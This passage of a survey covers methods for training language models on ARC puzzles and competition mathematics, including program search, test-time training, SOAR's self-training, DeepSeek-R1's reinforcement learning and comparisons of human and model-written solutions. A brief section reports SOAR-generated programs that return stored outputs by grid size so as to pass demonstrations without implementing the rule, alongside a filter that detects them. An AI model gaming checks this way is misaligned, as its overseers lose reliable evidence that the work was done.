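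Choosing which operations to include is hard. If an operation is missing and no combination of the others can replace it, the search fails however long it runs. But adding operations makes the search larger. Going from 20 operations to 100 raises the number of six-step programs from 64 million to a trillion. *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) with Object-centric Models* (2023) also objects to adding knowledge on principle. Chollet's measure of intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so a solver that succeeds because its designer supplied more knowledge is less intelligent by that measure, even if its score goes up.

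Acquaviva and colleagues kept adding and reorganising operations but could not guarantee that their 103 covered every puzzle. Five years later, *The Price of an Explanation* (2026) reported a similar difficulty with two human-designed sets. The researchers then used those sets as drafts for a machine to extend, with one language model listing the recurring concepts in 1,000 training puzzles and another helping to write operations for them, producing 91 functions.

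In *Addressing the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus via Procedural Example Generation*, Hodel (2024) also recorded his understanding of the 400 training puzzles by writing a program for each one that generates new examples of the same rule. He varied features such as grid size and number of objects, even if they were the same in all the original examples, as long as the rule did not require them to be fixed. Solutions written for the original puzzles can fail on these broader examples because their authors had to judge how far each rule extends. Moffitt (2025), in *ARC-GEN*, ran another team's human-written solutions on Hodel's examples and found a success rate of only 3.7%, although the same programs scored 100% on examples that stayed closer to the original puzzles.

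A search can also start from a finished program. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, started from Hodel's solutions and looked for small changes that would reproduce the wrong answers people had given. Trying every single-line change, more than 16 million in total, accounted for 25.8% of the wrong answers on the training puzzles. A language model that saw each answer and proposed a few edits accounted for about twice as many. They aimed to explain errors, not to solve puzzles, but the result suggests that a language model can search small changes to a human-written program far more efficiently than enumeration can.

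### From a hundred programs to 400,000 puzzles

In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) used a language model to create variations on human-written programs. They began with 100 "seeds", each written by hand for one training puzzle. A seed contains a description of the puzzle in words, a Python function that solves it and another function that generates suitable inputs. The language model combined and altered the descriptions to invent new puzzles, then wrote code for each one, using similar seeds as examples. Running this code produced the puzzle's grids. They later added 60 seeds and eventually generated 400,000 puzzles.

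The researchers trained two copies of the same 8-billion-parameter model on such puzzles. One learned to write a program f, which they call induction, and the other learned to write the output grid y directly, which they call transduction. Their losses are

L_induction = − log p(f | D, x)

L_transduction = − log p(y | D, x)

where D stands for the demonstrations and x for the test input. The induction loss is the behaviour-cloning loss with a whole program as the recorded action. Neither loss contains anything about how a person arrived at the program.

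On 400 validation puzzles, the induction model solved 18.8% and the transduction model 15.3%. Using transduction as a fallback for induction raised the total to 26.5%, because most of the puzzles solved by one model were not solved by the other. Induction did better on exact calculation and on combining several concepts, while transduction did better on vaguer perceptual patterns. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) describes the same division in that year's contest, reporting that the best entries using only one approach scored around 40% and that every top score came from combining the two.

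The experiments that varied the number of seeds tell us more about the value of human records than these scores do. Adding synthetic puzzles kept improving the models, but adding seeds soon stopped helping. Li and colleagues conjecture that each seed introduces a few core concepts and that a modest number of seeds covers nearly all the important ones. (By Moffitt's count, the seeds cover 27% of the training puzzles.) The quality of the synthetic puzzles also mattered, as the induction model's score fell from 18.8% to 11.1% when a weaker language model wrote the descriptions. This evidence suggests that a small, varied set of human-written seeds is valuable, but that a large collection would add little.

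### Test-time training step by step

Test-time training extends direct prediction by training the model on the puzzle it is solving. Cole and Osman (2025), in *Don't Throw the Baby Out with the Bathwater*, describe an early version that won an ARC contest in 2023 and later reached 58% on the private test set. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, give the clearest account of which parts of the method matter.

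1. Before it sees any test puzzle, a language model trains on artificial ones. Some come from Hodel's generators and others from 6,426 generators that GPT-4 models wrote.
2. When a new puzzle arrives, the solver sets aside one demonstration and treats it as the test. In the small puzzle from the first section, the solver could show the model the grid where colour 2 runs down the left side and ask it to complete the one with colour 3 on the right. A puzzle with K demonstrations gives K such leave-one-out tasks, and the solver also shuffles the order of the remaining demonstrations.
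3. The solver makes altered copies by rotating, flipping and recolouring whole tasks. A rotated copy of the small puzzle would have the colour run sideways. It keeps at most 250 training examples per puzzle.
4. The model trains briefly on these examples. Most of its weights stay fixed, and the training adjusts only an adapter, a comparatively small set of added weights that serves this one puzzle.
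5. The adapted model predicts the answer to several rotated and flipped versions of the real test, and the solver turns each prediction back to the original orientation. The three most frequent answers from each version go into a final vote, which selects the two answers that the contest rules allow.

For a leave-one-out task with grid pairs (x₁, y₁) to (x_K, y_K), the training loss in step 4 is

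L = − Σₖ log p(yₖ | x₁, y₁, …, xₖ), with k running from 2 to K

It starts at 2 because nobody could infer the rule before seeing one complete pair.

Akyürek, Damani and colleagues removed one component at a time, using a 1-billion-parameter model and 80 validation puzzles.

| Version | Puzzles solved, of 80 |
|---|---|
| No test-time training | 5 |
| Full method | 29 |
| Loss on the set-aside output only | 26 |
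| One adapter shared by all puzzles | 22 |
| Single grid pairs instead of leave-one-out tasks | 18 |
| No altered copies | 13 |

The paper prints 5 and 29 as percentages, but it also calls a loss of 11 puzzles a 38% drop, which is correct only if 29 is a number of puzzles. The altered copies contributed most. They rely on a human judgement that an ARC rule stays essentially the same when someone rotates or recolours the grids, but expressing that judgement takes a few lines of code and no recordings.

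On the full set of 400 validation puzzles, test-time training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 18.3% to 47.1%. The transduction model of Li and colleagues reached 53.0% with the same method. Adding their program synthesizer raised the score to 61.9% according to the paper's text, or 62.8% according to its results table. People averaged 60.2%. These results are from 2024, and the same table already lists OpenAI's o3 at 82.8%. The combined system scored 47.5% on a set of puzzles that ARC Prize keeps largely hidden. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that those puzzles may differ more from the training data, and acknowledge that the model may have encountered the public ones before.

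Human records contributed to this system. Hodel wrote his generators by hand, and LARC's descriptions helped GPT-4 write better descriptions, which guided it in inventing new puzzles. Leaving out those invented puzzles improved the results, so expanding human work with a language model does not always help. But the procedure uses no human trajectories. Akyürek and colleagues state that they train on pairs of grids "without intermediate reasoning steps or explicit function descriptions".

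### Where human trajectories could fit in

The auxiliary knowledge that Kim, Choi and colleagues propose, such as the regions people tend to select, could enter test-time training as a hint Aₖ for each output:

L = − Σₖ log p(yₖ | x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, Aₖ)

Aₖ would be hard to obtain. People using the O2ARC website edited the test grid, while the leave-one-out tasks consist of demonstrations, so even the 400 puzzles in ARCTraj have no recorded human steps for the grids that test-time training uses. Solvers would need predicted hints for these puzzles too, and any mistakes in the predictions would enter the training data. The altered copies are a smaller problem. If the solver rotates a grid 90 degrees clockwise, it must also rotate the selected region and change "move left" to "move up".

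Even if the hints helped, the human records might not be the reason. A region that people select is often just an object, which an algorithm like the one behind the Decision Transformer's object map can find without human records. A convincing experiment would therefore compare hints from people, hints from an object finder, and no hints. Kim, Choi and colleagues have not trained the predictor, so they have argued for this use of trajectories but not yet tested it.

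Cole and Osman provide some indirect evidence that information about steps can help. They generated part of their training data by combining operations at random, and they trained their model to name the operations as well as draw the output grid. The model did better with both targets than with either one alone. Here a script supplied the steps, and the only extra work was writing the operations.

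### Program search and fine-tuning on unfamiliar puzzles

The high scores of test-time training leave it unclear whether the model learns an unfamiliar rule from a new puzzle or only recovers something learned in earlier training. Ouellette tested this in a controlled comparison. He trained solvers on 14 simple tasks, such as flipping a grid, shifting its contents one cell to the right or turning its coloured cells green. He then tested them on seven tasks that combine the same elements in new ways, with ten examples of each and three minutes per example.

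Ouellette's own solver, GridCoder 2, builds a program one instruction at a time. A network takes the grids produced so far and the target as input and proposes next instructions. The solver runs the most promising one and feeds the resulting grid back to the network. It returns to earlier alternatives when they look more probable. Since it always works from real intermediate grids, it doesn't have to predict a distant waypoint. For test-time fine-tuning, he used the system that came second in the 2024 ARC contest. To keep the comparison fair, he started its language model from random weights and removed alterations that would have turned training tasks into test tasks.

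| Method | Success on the seven new tasks |
|---|---|
| GridCoder 2 | 80% |
| Earlier GridCoder, which does not run partial programs | 43% |
| GridCoder 2's network without the search | 10% |
| Test-time fine-tuning from random weights | 10% |
| The same, with all alterations restored | 36% |
| Pretrained weights and all alterations, no test-time fine-tuning | 50% |
| Pretrained weights, all alterations and test-time fine-tuning | 90% |

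The drop from 80% to 10% without the search shows how much GridCoder 2 depends on trying alternatives and checking them. The 43% is harder to interpret because the earlier GridCoder also used a different set of operations.

Fine-tuning beat GridCoder 2 once it had its usual advantages, and Ouellette examined why. No training task shifts a grid to the left, for instance, but flipping a "shift right" task produces one that does, so the restored alterations showed the model the supposedly new rule. He concludes that test-time fine-tuning mostly brings out knowledge the model already has, and he found no substantial evidence that the model learns new rules at test time. He also argues that the public puzzles in the evaluation by Akyürek and colleagues cannot show whether it does, because their model may have already seen similar ones.

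This is a small study by the designer of the winning method, and seven tasks cannot represent ARC. A language model that starts from random weights and trains on 14 kinds of task is also a much weaker learner than the models people use. Still, the comparison shows that a model can score high after test-time training while learning little that is new.

GridCoder 2 also had an advantage, because Ouellette wrote its operations and every test task could be built from them. When he tried real puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 training set, an enlarged set of 45 operations could express at most 18 of them. The search solved 15, which is most of the puzzles that the human-written operations could express but only 1.5% of the training set.

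Within those limits, GridCoder 2 could depart from its training examples. Ouellette had trained the network on his own programs, one instruction at a time, and some contained redundant steps. One program cropped the grid after shifting it upwards, although the shift had already discarded the cells that went over the edge. When GridCoder 2 had to shift a grid diagonally, it left out the crop. The solver accepted any program that produced the right grids, so it could find a shorter solution than the one Ouellette had written.

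## The case for training on the solver's own attempts

GridCoder 2 still began from Ouellette's programs, but some researchers argue that a solver with a reliable checker needs no demonstrator. It can attempt each problem many times, keep the attempts that pass the check and train on those. DeepSeek has made this case prominently. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, its researchers Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) object that human reasoning traces are slow to scale up, carry people's cognitive biases into the model, and cap its performance at the level of the examples.

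The difference in scale is large on ARC. ARCTraj contains about 10,000 human solutions to 400 puzzles, while SOAR, a self-training solver from 2025, generates up to 2.4 million programs for the same puzzles in a single round. Most of these programs are wrong, but a computer can check them by running them.

The claim that imitating people caps a model's ability is partly right. People can only record solutions they can find, and few can write out solutions to very hard mathematics. But a model that imitates many people could combine one person's geometry with another's algebra, and researchers can continue training it with reinforcement learning afterward.

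Human traces may also teach a way of working that suits people better than machines. People write solutions for readers who can fill in gaps, while a language model can write and reread thousands of tokens of its own working. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek, 2025) argues that human-written answers often leave out the steps where the writer reflects and checks. A model trained on them would learn to proceed as if it already knew the solution. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) similarly found that prompt templates prescribing how to reason reduced the variety of a model's hypotheses and worsened its results, though training on examples may work differently from prompting.

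### From STaR to SOAR

The self-training loop for language models goes back to STaR (the Self-Taught Reasoner), which Zelikman and colleagues published in 2022. The researchers gave a model a few worked examples and had it write out reasoning and an answer for each question in a set with known answers. They kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, fine-tuned the original model on it, and repeated the process with the improved model. When the model got a question wrong, they gave it the correct answer as a hint and asked for reasoning that led to it.

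The hint wouldn't help much on ARC, where the demonstrations already show the correct outputs. *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, 2025) presents another use for failures. Its solver, SOAR, learns both to write Python programs and to repair them.

1. For each of the 400 training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, a language model writes 3,000 programs, and the solver runs them on the puzzle's grids.
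2. The model then makes 3,000 attempts at repair. Its prompt contains a failed program, the grids that the program produced and the grids it should have produced. The solver mostly picks programs that already fit some demonstrations, but it sometimes tries less promising ones.
3. The solver relabels programs by what they actually compute. Even a failed program is a correct solution to the puzzle whose outputs are the grids it produced.
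4. The researchers fine-tune the original model on up to 50 relabelled programs per puzzle, half from the most accurate and half from the least accurate, and on up to 50 successful repairs.
5. The improved model returns to step 1.

In the small puzzle from the first section, a coloured cell extends to the bottom of its column. Suppose a program colours only the next cell down:

```
the puzzle               the relabelled puzzle
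2 0 0  ->  2 0 0         2 0 0  ->  2 0 0
0 0 0      2 0 0         0 0 0      2 0 0
0 0 0      2 0 0         0 0 0      0 0 0
```

The program fails the puzzle on the left, but it is a perfect solution to the one on the right. The two training losses are

L_sample = − log p(f | D′, x)

L_repair = − log p(f⁺ | f, D, x, y_f)

where f is a program, D the original demonstrations, D′ the relabelled ones, x the test input, f⁺ the repaired program and y_f the grids that f produced from the demonstration inputs. Both are the behaviour-cloning loss again, with the model's own programs as the recorded actions.

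Relabelling helped little. A 14-billion-parameter model solved 29.3% of the training puzzles before any fine-tuning and 34.7% after training only on its correct programs. With relabelled programs, it solved 36.5% when the researchers chose the best and worst attempts, and 32.4% when they chose at random. Learning to repair made a larger difference. Training the repairer raised the score of the whole search from 34.8% to 42.9%, with the same model, not fine-tuned, writing the first programs in both cases.

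After four rounds on the training puzzles, SOAR ran two more on the 400 public evaluation puzzles. The solver did not have the correct test outputs, so it chose programs by how well they fitted the demonstrations and how many other programs gave the same answer. In these rounds, Pourcel and colleagues retrained the solver only to write programs, not to repair them, because their method of training repairs needs the correct outputs. The table gives the percentage of evaluation puzzles solved.

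| Model | One attempt | 6,000 attempts, no training | SOAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-Coder, 7 billion parameters | 1.00 | 14.25 | 36.25 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 1.00 | 19.87 | 42.75 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder, 32 billion | 1.50 | 25.25 | 44.38 |
| Qwen-2.5, 72 billion | 1.75 | 25.62 | 44.88 |
| Mistral Large 2, 123 billion | 2.50 | 26.25 | 45.50 |
| All five, with a joint vote | – | – | 52.00 |

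Some of these gains came from training on other models' attempts. Before the last two rounds, Pourcel and colleagues trained each model on programs from all five models. The smallest model scored 33.0% after this training, compared with 19.9% when it learned only from its own programs, so much of its improvement was closer to distillation than to self-training.

### The human input that remains in SOAR

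Pourcel and colleagues trained SOAR without human-written solutions to ARC puzzles. They write that it learns "solely from its own synthesis attempts" and removes any dependence on human engineering and datasets, but it still relied on both. People designed the 400 training puzzles, and the correct outputs determine which programs and repairs count as successful. The researchers also wrote the prompts, each of which included a solved example from another training puzzle. The models had already learned Python from large amounts of existing code, which may have included Hodel's published solutions to the training puzzles.

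The scores also don't show whether SOAR is better off without human solutions. Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on puzzles derived from human-written seeds, and its programs solved 38.0% of the same evaluation puzzles with 20,000 attempts per puzzle. SOAR's 7-billion-parameter model solved 36.25% with 6,000. The two systems started from different base models, and only SOAR trained on the evaluation puzzles, so we can't isolate the effect of the human seeds.

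Self-training also produces bad examples of its own. Some of SOAR's programs checked the input grid's size and returned a stored output for it. Such a program can pass every demonstration without implementing the rule. Pourcel and colleagues note that a filter can catch these programs by checking whether an output grid appears in the code.

### Reinforcement learning without example traces

DeepSeek tested the approach on a much larger scale with R1-Zero. The starting point was DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. Guo and colleagues skipped the usual fine-tuning on example answers because they suspected that "human-defined reasoning patterns may limit model exploration". They prompted the model only to give its reasoning and then an answer. The model made 16 attempts at each question, which were scored by simple rules for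 correct answers and the requested format, but not for the reasoning itself.

Training ran for 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, about 5.3 million in all. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the average score of a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. (The first version of the report gave 71.0%, the figure cited in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025).) The model's answers grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches, although no one had given it examples of this during the reinforcement learning.

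R1-Zero had probably seen examples of reasoning earlier in its training. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the base model's training text contained a large amount of reasoning, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero therefore shows that a model already trained on a lot of reasoning can improve without further demonstrations, but not that a model could learn to reason without any.

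R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek began training the finished R1 on a few thousand curated traces, which it calls cold-start data. Most of the reasoning in them came from R1-Zero. DeepSeek kept R1-Zero's attempts that had correct answers and a readable format, and annotators rewrote some of them in a natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results.

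DeepSeek's explanation for this step has changed. The current version of the report calls the motive "primarily product-driven", because users find first-person reasoning more engaging, and warns that the style may also win unwarranted trust. An earlier version, quoted in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), also cited better performance than R1-Zero. The published scores at each stage are mixed:

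| Stage | AIME 2024 (%) | Chinese high-school olympiad, CNMO 2024 (%) | Codeforces programming rating | Following instructions, IF-Eval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 88.1 | 1,444 | 46.6 |
| Base model after cold-start fine-tuning | 59.0 | 58.0 | 1,534 | 71.7 |
| After reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 73.9 | 1,687 | 72.0 |
| After a second, broader fine-tuning | 78.1 | 77.3 | 1,746 | 78.1 |
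| Finished R1 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 2,029 | 83.3 |

The model that started from the curated traces was much worse than R1-Zero at mathematics, which DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples. Later training closed the gap on AIME but not on the Chinese olympiad. The remaining gap might be because human patterns restrict a model, but it might also be because DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which it found slightly reduced performance. The traces were also edited versions of R1-Zero's own work, so the scores are weak evidence about training on solutions that people write from scratch.

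### When every attempt fails

Learning from one's own attempts requires an occasional success. DeepSeek's training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares the 16 attempts at a question with one another. An attempt with reward rᵢ receives the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁ … r₁₆)) / std(r₁ … r₁₆)

where std is the standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If one attempt earns 1 and the other fifteen earn 0, the mean is 0.0625 and the standard deviation 0.242. The success gets an advantage of 3.87 and each failure gets −0.26.

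If all 16 attempts fail, they get the same reward for correctness, so every numerator is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, but programmers usually add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Every advantage is therefore 0, and so is the gradient, which determines how this reward adjusts the model's weights. The attempts may still earn different rewards for format, and a small penalty keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself, but neither provides information about how to solve the problem.

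How often this happens depends on the model's chance of success, p. All 16 attempts fail with probability (1 − p)¹⁶.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that all 16 fail | Average number of groups up to the first success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.5% | 1.2 |
| 1% | 85.1% | 6.7 |
| 0.1% | 98.4% | 63 |
| 1 in a million | 99.998% | 62,500 |

The agent in the earlier example, which paints ARC grids at random, succeeded about once in 11 billion attempts. At that rate, it would need roughly 700 million groups.

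These figures assume that p stays fixed. In practice a model also learns from easier problems, which can help it solve harder ones. A recorded human solution could add a training signal even when the model would almost never find the steps itself, because the behaviour-cloning loss produces a gradient whenever the model gives those steps a probability below 1. DAIL, a method covered in the next section, uses expert solutions for this purpose. SOAR's relabelling also turns a failed attempt into a training example, but for a different and often easier puzzle.

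Reinforcement learning of this kind also depends on the checker. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training questions because it is hard to determine whether a proof is correct. For tasks without a reliable reward, it used human annotation and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps.

### How training changes the range of solutions

Training that mostly reinforces what a model can already do may narrow its range of solutions. Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues compared published models that had been through reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning or both (*RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, ICLR 2026). They sampled 256 solutions per problem from each model, grouped those with similar wording, and counted the groups. The table gives the average number of groups for 1.5-billion-parameter models on AIME 2024 and 7-billion-parameter models on HumanEval, a programming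 test.

| Training after the base model | AIME, correct | AIME, incorrect | HumanEval, correct | HumanEval, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | 88.2 | 23.6 | 54.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.3 | 46.1 | 5.8 | 4.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 22.2 | 82.2 | 48.9 | 8.4 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 22.5 | 22.6 | 26.6 | 3.5 |

Reinforcement learning removed many kinds of wrong solution, but it usually removed some kinds of right solution too. This helps explain a result by Yue and colleagues, which Matsutani and colleagues cite, about pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A model trained by reinforcement learning scores higher than its base model when k is small, but lower when k is large enough. Training made the model more reliable on problems the base model could sometimes solve, but did not enable it to solve new ones.

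Supervised fine-tuning increased the number of distinct correct solutions, and Matsutani and colleagues conclude that it teaches strategies the base model lacked. Part of the increase may come from higher accuracy, since a model that gets more of its 256 answers right has more chances to produce different correct solutions. The models also came from several developers and had different training data, so they differed in more than the type of training.

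The fine-tuning traces that Matsutani and colleagues used came from reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 rather than people. Their results therefore give a reason to train on solutions from outside the model, but those solutions could come from another model that learned from its own attempts.

### ARC scores in late 2026

Current ARC scores depend on the harness, the software that presents a puzzle or game to the model and carries out its actions. In *VISTA* (2026), Han, Hu and colleagues built a harness for ARC-AGI-3 that shows images to the model and lets it look back at any past frame. ARC-AGI-3 scores compare the number of actions a model needs with the number first-time human players needed, and the maximum score is 100.

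Land's solver generates up to 29 candidate answers and has a model judge them. In February 2026 it held the highest verified score on ARC-AGI-2's semi-private puzzles, which ARC Prize keeps largely hidden. The solver predates both models in the other rows.

| Benchmark | Model | Harness | Score | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private puzzles | GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 | Land's solver | 72.9% | February 2026 |
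| ARC-AGI-3, 25 public games | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC Prize's official baseline | 13.33 | October 2026 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | VISTA | 99.00 | October 2026 |
| | Claude Opus 5 | ARC Prize's official baseline | 40.68 | October 2026 |
| | Claude Opus 5 | VISTA | 100.00 | October 2026 |

Both rows for GPT-5.6 Sol used the same weights. Replacing text grids with images raised its score from 13.33 to 47.32. More time, a continuous conversation and a place to keep notes raised it to 70.05, and most of the remaining gain came from the stored frames. With Claude Opus 5, VISTA finished all 25 games in 7,302 actions, 57.4% fewer than the human players took.

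Neither side can use these results as evidence, because the companies do not publish what the models trained on. Training may have included people's worked solutions, reinforcement learning on similar puzzles and games, traces distilled from other models, or all of these. The 25 games are also public, so the training data could have included them or people's solutions to them. To isolate the effect of human traces, researchers would have to vary the training data while keeping the model and harness the same, which outsiders cannot do with closed models.

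## Why human-written solutions often teach language models poorly

Researchers who distrust human traces object to the reasoning itself and to the form in which it is written. A solution written for human readers may teach a model little even if every line is right. Rewriting the solutions can address that problem while keeping the experts' knowledge, but it won't help if the reasoning is at fault.

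Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where people and models have solved the same problems and a computer can check the final answers.

### Fifty problems and four versions of each solution

Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, compared human and model solutions to the same 50 problems. The team, based mainly at the chip maker Nvidia, picked the problems at random from a forum for competition mathematics. Most are about as hard as the AIME or the US olympiad. Former competitors, now students, professors and engineers, wrote the solutions, which went through four versions:

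1. The volunteers explained their thinking in great detail. The researchers asked them not to imitate the style of reasoning models.
2. Each solution gained marked phases, with headings such as "But wait..." for an obstacle and "Let's try another approach" for a new start.
3. A section on special cases followed the restatement of the problem, because teachers often have students try a much simpler version first.
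4. The steps moved into the order in which someone might discover them, so that conclusions no longer came before the reasons for them.

The researchers published all four versions as a dataset, Nemotron-Math-HumanReasoning. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion parameters, on each version separately. They also fine-tuned it on 50 traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from the same developer. QwQ attempted each problem 512 times, and the researchers kept one trace that reached the correct answer, favouring traces about as long as the human solutions.

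The test had 256 problems from two American competitions. Each model answered every problem 64 times. In the table, pass@1 is the average accuracy of a single attempt, and the last column gives the share of problems on which the model's most common answer was right.

| Training data for Qwen2.5-32B | Examples | Average length in tokens | Pass@1 (%) | Majority of 64 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions, version 1 | 50 | 2,679 | 5.51 | 15.23 |
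| Human solutions, version 2 | 50 | 2,840 | 5.04 | 13.28 |
| Human solutions, version 3 | 50 | 3,088 | 3.88 | 10.94 |
| Human solutions, version 4 | 50 | 3,171 | 4.47 | 13.28 |
| Version 4, edited by a model on instructions alone | 50 | 2,591 | 7.82 | 17.97 |
| Version 4, edited by a model with QwQ traces as examples | 50 | 1,367 | 10.03 | 15.62 |
| Solutions from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, five variants | 2,499–4,953 | 1,162–1,406 | 11.10–12.36 | 14.45–15.75 |
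| QwQ traces | 50 | 3,444 | 19.29 | 33.59 |
| No training, 20 QwQ traces in the prompt | – | – | 5.38 | 13.28 |

The model trained on version 1 solved an average of about 14 problems per pass through the test, while the model trained on QwQ's traces solved about 49. Models trained on the later versions, which the researchers had revised to make the reasoning clearer, all scored slightly lower than the version 1 model. The human solutions look better under majority voting. With version 1, the most common answer was right on 15.23% of the problems, close to the 16.14% of Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a specialist mathematics model more than twice the size. The trained model could often find the right answer, but not reliably.

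The edited solutions are the best evidence in this study that form matters. Du and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct revise version 4, telling it to keep the content and add self-checking. One of the two edits more than doubled pass@1, although it also shortened the text by more than half. They credit the improvement to a more consistent structure, and suspect that the original solutions were less effective because several people with different styles wrote them. They did not test this by training on solutions written by one person.

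Familiar wording can't explain the whole gap, however, so QwQ's traces must have contained something more. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct is a version of the model being trained, so its own solutions should be at least as easy for that model to learn from as QwQ's. Yet training on thousands of them brought pass@1 to only about 12%.

Du and colleagues varied the traces to find out what mattered. Fifty QwQ traces with wrong final answers worked as well as correct ones (21.21%). Removing the ten most common phrases like "but wait" barely lowered the score (18.70%). Five traces each for ten problems did as well as one trace each for fifty. Longer traces helped somewhat, raising the majority score from 26.95% at about 2,400 tokens to 37.11% at about 7,900. They conclude that the underlying structure of the reasoning matters most, but they infer this from changes that made little or no difference and did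 not measure structure directly.

### What the comparison cannot separate

The training settings favoured QwQ. Du and colleagues tried several learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the weights, on the QwQ traces and used the best one throughout. With a rate ten times higher or lower, even the QwQ traces gave only 6.52% or 8.53%. Human solutions might have done better with a rate chosen for them.

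It is also unclear whether the human solutions harmed the model or merely failed to help, because the study gives no score for Qwen2.5-32B without training or examples. The nearest figure is the 5.38% in the bottom row, which is about the same as the score after training on version 1.

The main results come from one base model and 50 problems. Of two smaller models from the same family trained on QwQ's traces, the one with 7 billion parameters scored below Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, and the one with 14 billion scored only slightly above it. QwQ and the base model share a developer, and their similarity may explain some of QwQ's advantage over people in teaching it.

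The most important limit on what the experiment shows about human reasoning is that the volunteers wrote their solutions up. Even version 4 reconstructs an order of discovery afterwards, and the researchers designed the format that includes the "But wait..." headings. Ericsson and Simon's work on verbal reports gives good reason to expect such an account to differ from what people say while they are still stuck. The model learned poorly from these explanations, but the researchers did not test a record of the thinking that came before them.

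### How close a solution is to the model's own text

Text is in-distribution for a model if the model would be likely to produce it. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, propose that for training text, being in-distribution can matter as much as being correct, or more. They fine-tuned small models on human solutions and on traces from Gemma-2-27B-IT, a larger model. They split Gemma's traces by whether the final answer was right and trained on each group separately. The table gives each model's highest test accuracy during training.

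| Test | Model | Human solutions (%) | Gemma traces, wrong answers (%) | Gemma traces, right answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | Gemma-2-2B | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 39 | 59 | 58 |
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | Gemma-2-2B | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| | Gemma-2-9B | 30 | 32 | 34 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 19 | 23 | 22 |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56 | 53 | 52 |
| MBPP, short Python programs | Gemma-2-2B | 22 | 26 | 29 |
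| | Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 43 | 49 |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 45 | 47 |

Training on traces that all ended in wrong answers beat training on human solutions in eight of the nine rows. The exception is a model that already scored 53% on MATH-500 without training. The number of examples doesn't explain the result, since the MATH experiments used 7,500 human solutions and about 6,000 of each of the other kinds of trace.

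Training on human solutions barely improved scores on MATH-500. Gemma-2-2B scored 17% and Llama-3.1-8B scored 19%, the same as before this training when given four worked examples in the prompt. Some of the other differences are less reliable because the table uses each run's best score. By average score, Llama did worse on MATH-500 after training on wrong-answer traces (15%) than after training on human solutions (17%).

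Reasoning that leads to a wrong final answer is often mostly sound. One problem asks how many ways a student can choose four courses from six if the choice must include English and at least one of two mathematics courses. One Gemma trace correctly split the problem into three cases but miscounted two of them and reached 15. Another counted the same courses repeatedly but reached the correct answer, 9, by luck. Chandra and colleagues inspected ten Gemma traces with wrong answers and ten with right answers. Six of the wrong-answer traces had only minor problems, while four of the right-answer traces contained faulty reasoning.

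The researchers measured closeness by comparing the training loss before the model had learned from the data. On MATH, Gemma-2-2B began with a loss of 0.86 on the human solutions and about 0.57 on Gemma's traces. They then had the larger model paraphrase the human solutions without adding detail. Training on the paraphrases raised Gemma-2-2B from 17% to 20% and Gemma-2-9B from 30% to 37%, above the score from training on any of the larger model's own traces.

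The model predicts the paraphrases only slightly better than the originals. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, fell from 3.996 to 3.873. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss per token, so the average loss fell from 1.385 to 1.354, or about 2%. So small a change is unlikely to account for a seven-point gain by itself. Some of the gain may come from learning the expected format, since the paraphrase in the printed example ends with the "Final Answer" line that the prompt requests, and the human solution does not.

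Closeness also doesn't help when the reasoning is bad. Chandra and colleagues had Gemma write completely flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed them with its correct ones.

| Training data for Gemma-2-2B | Starting loss | Accuracy on MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | 0.86 | 17 |
| Gemma traces, right answers | 0.57 | 23 |
| The same, with 25% flawed | 0.55 | 18 |
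| The same, with 50% flawed | 0.59 | 14 |
| The same, with 75% flawed | 0.58 | 12 |
| All flawed | 0.59 | 8 |

The flawed traces were about as familiar to the model as the good ones, but training on them alone gave less than half the accuracy of training on the human solutions. A small model can apparently gain more from familiar text with some errors than from unfamiliar text without errors, but only if most of the reasoning is sound.

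### How far imitated style can go

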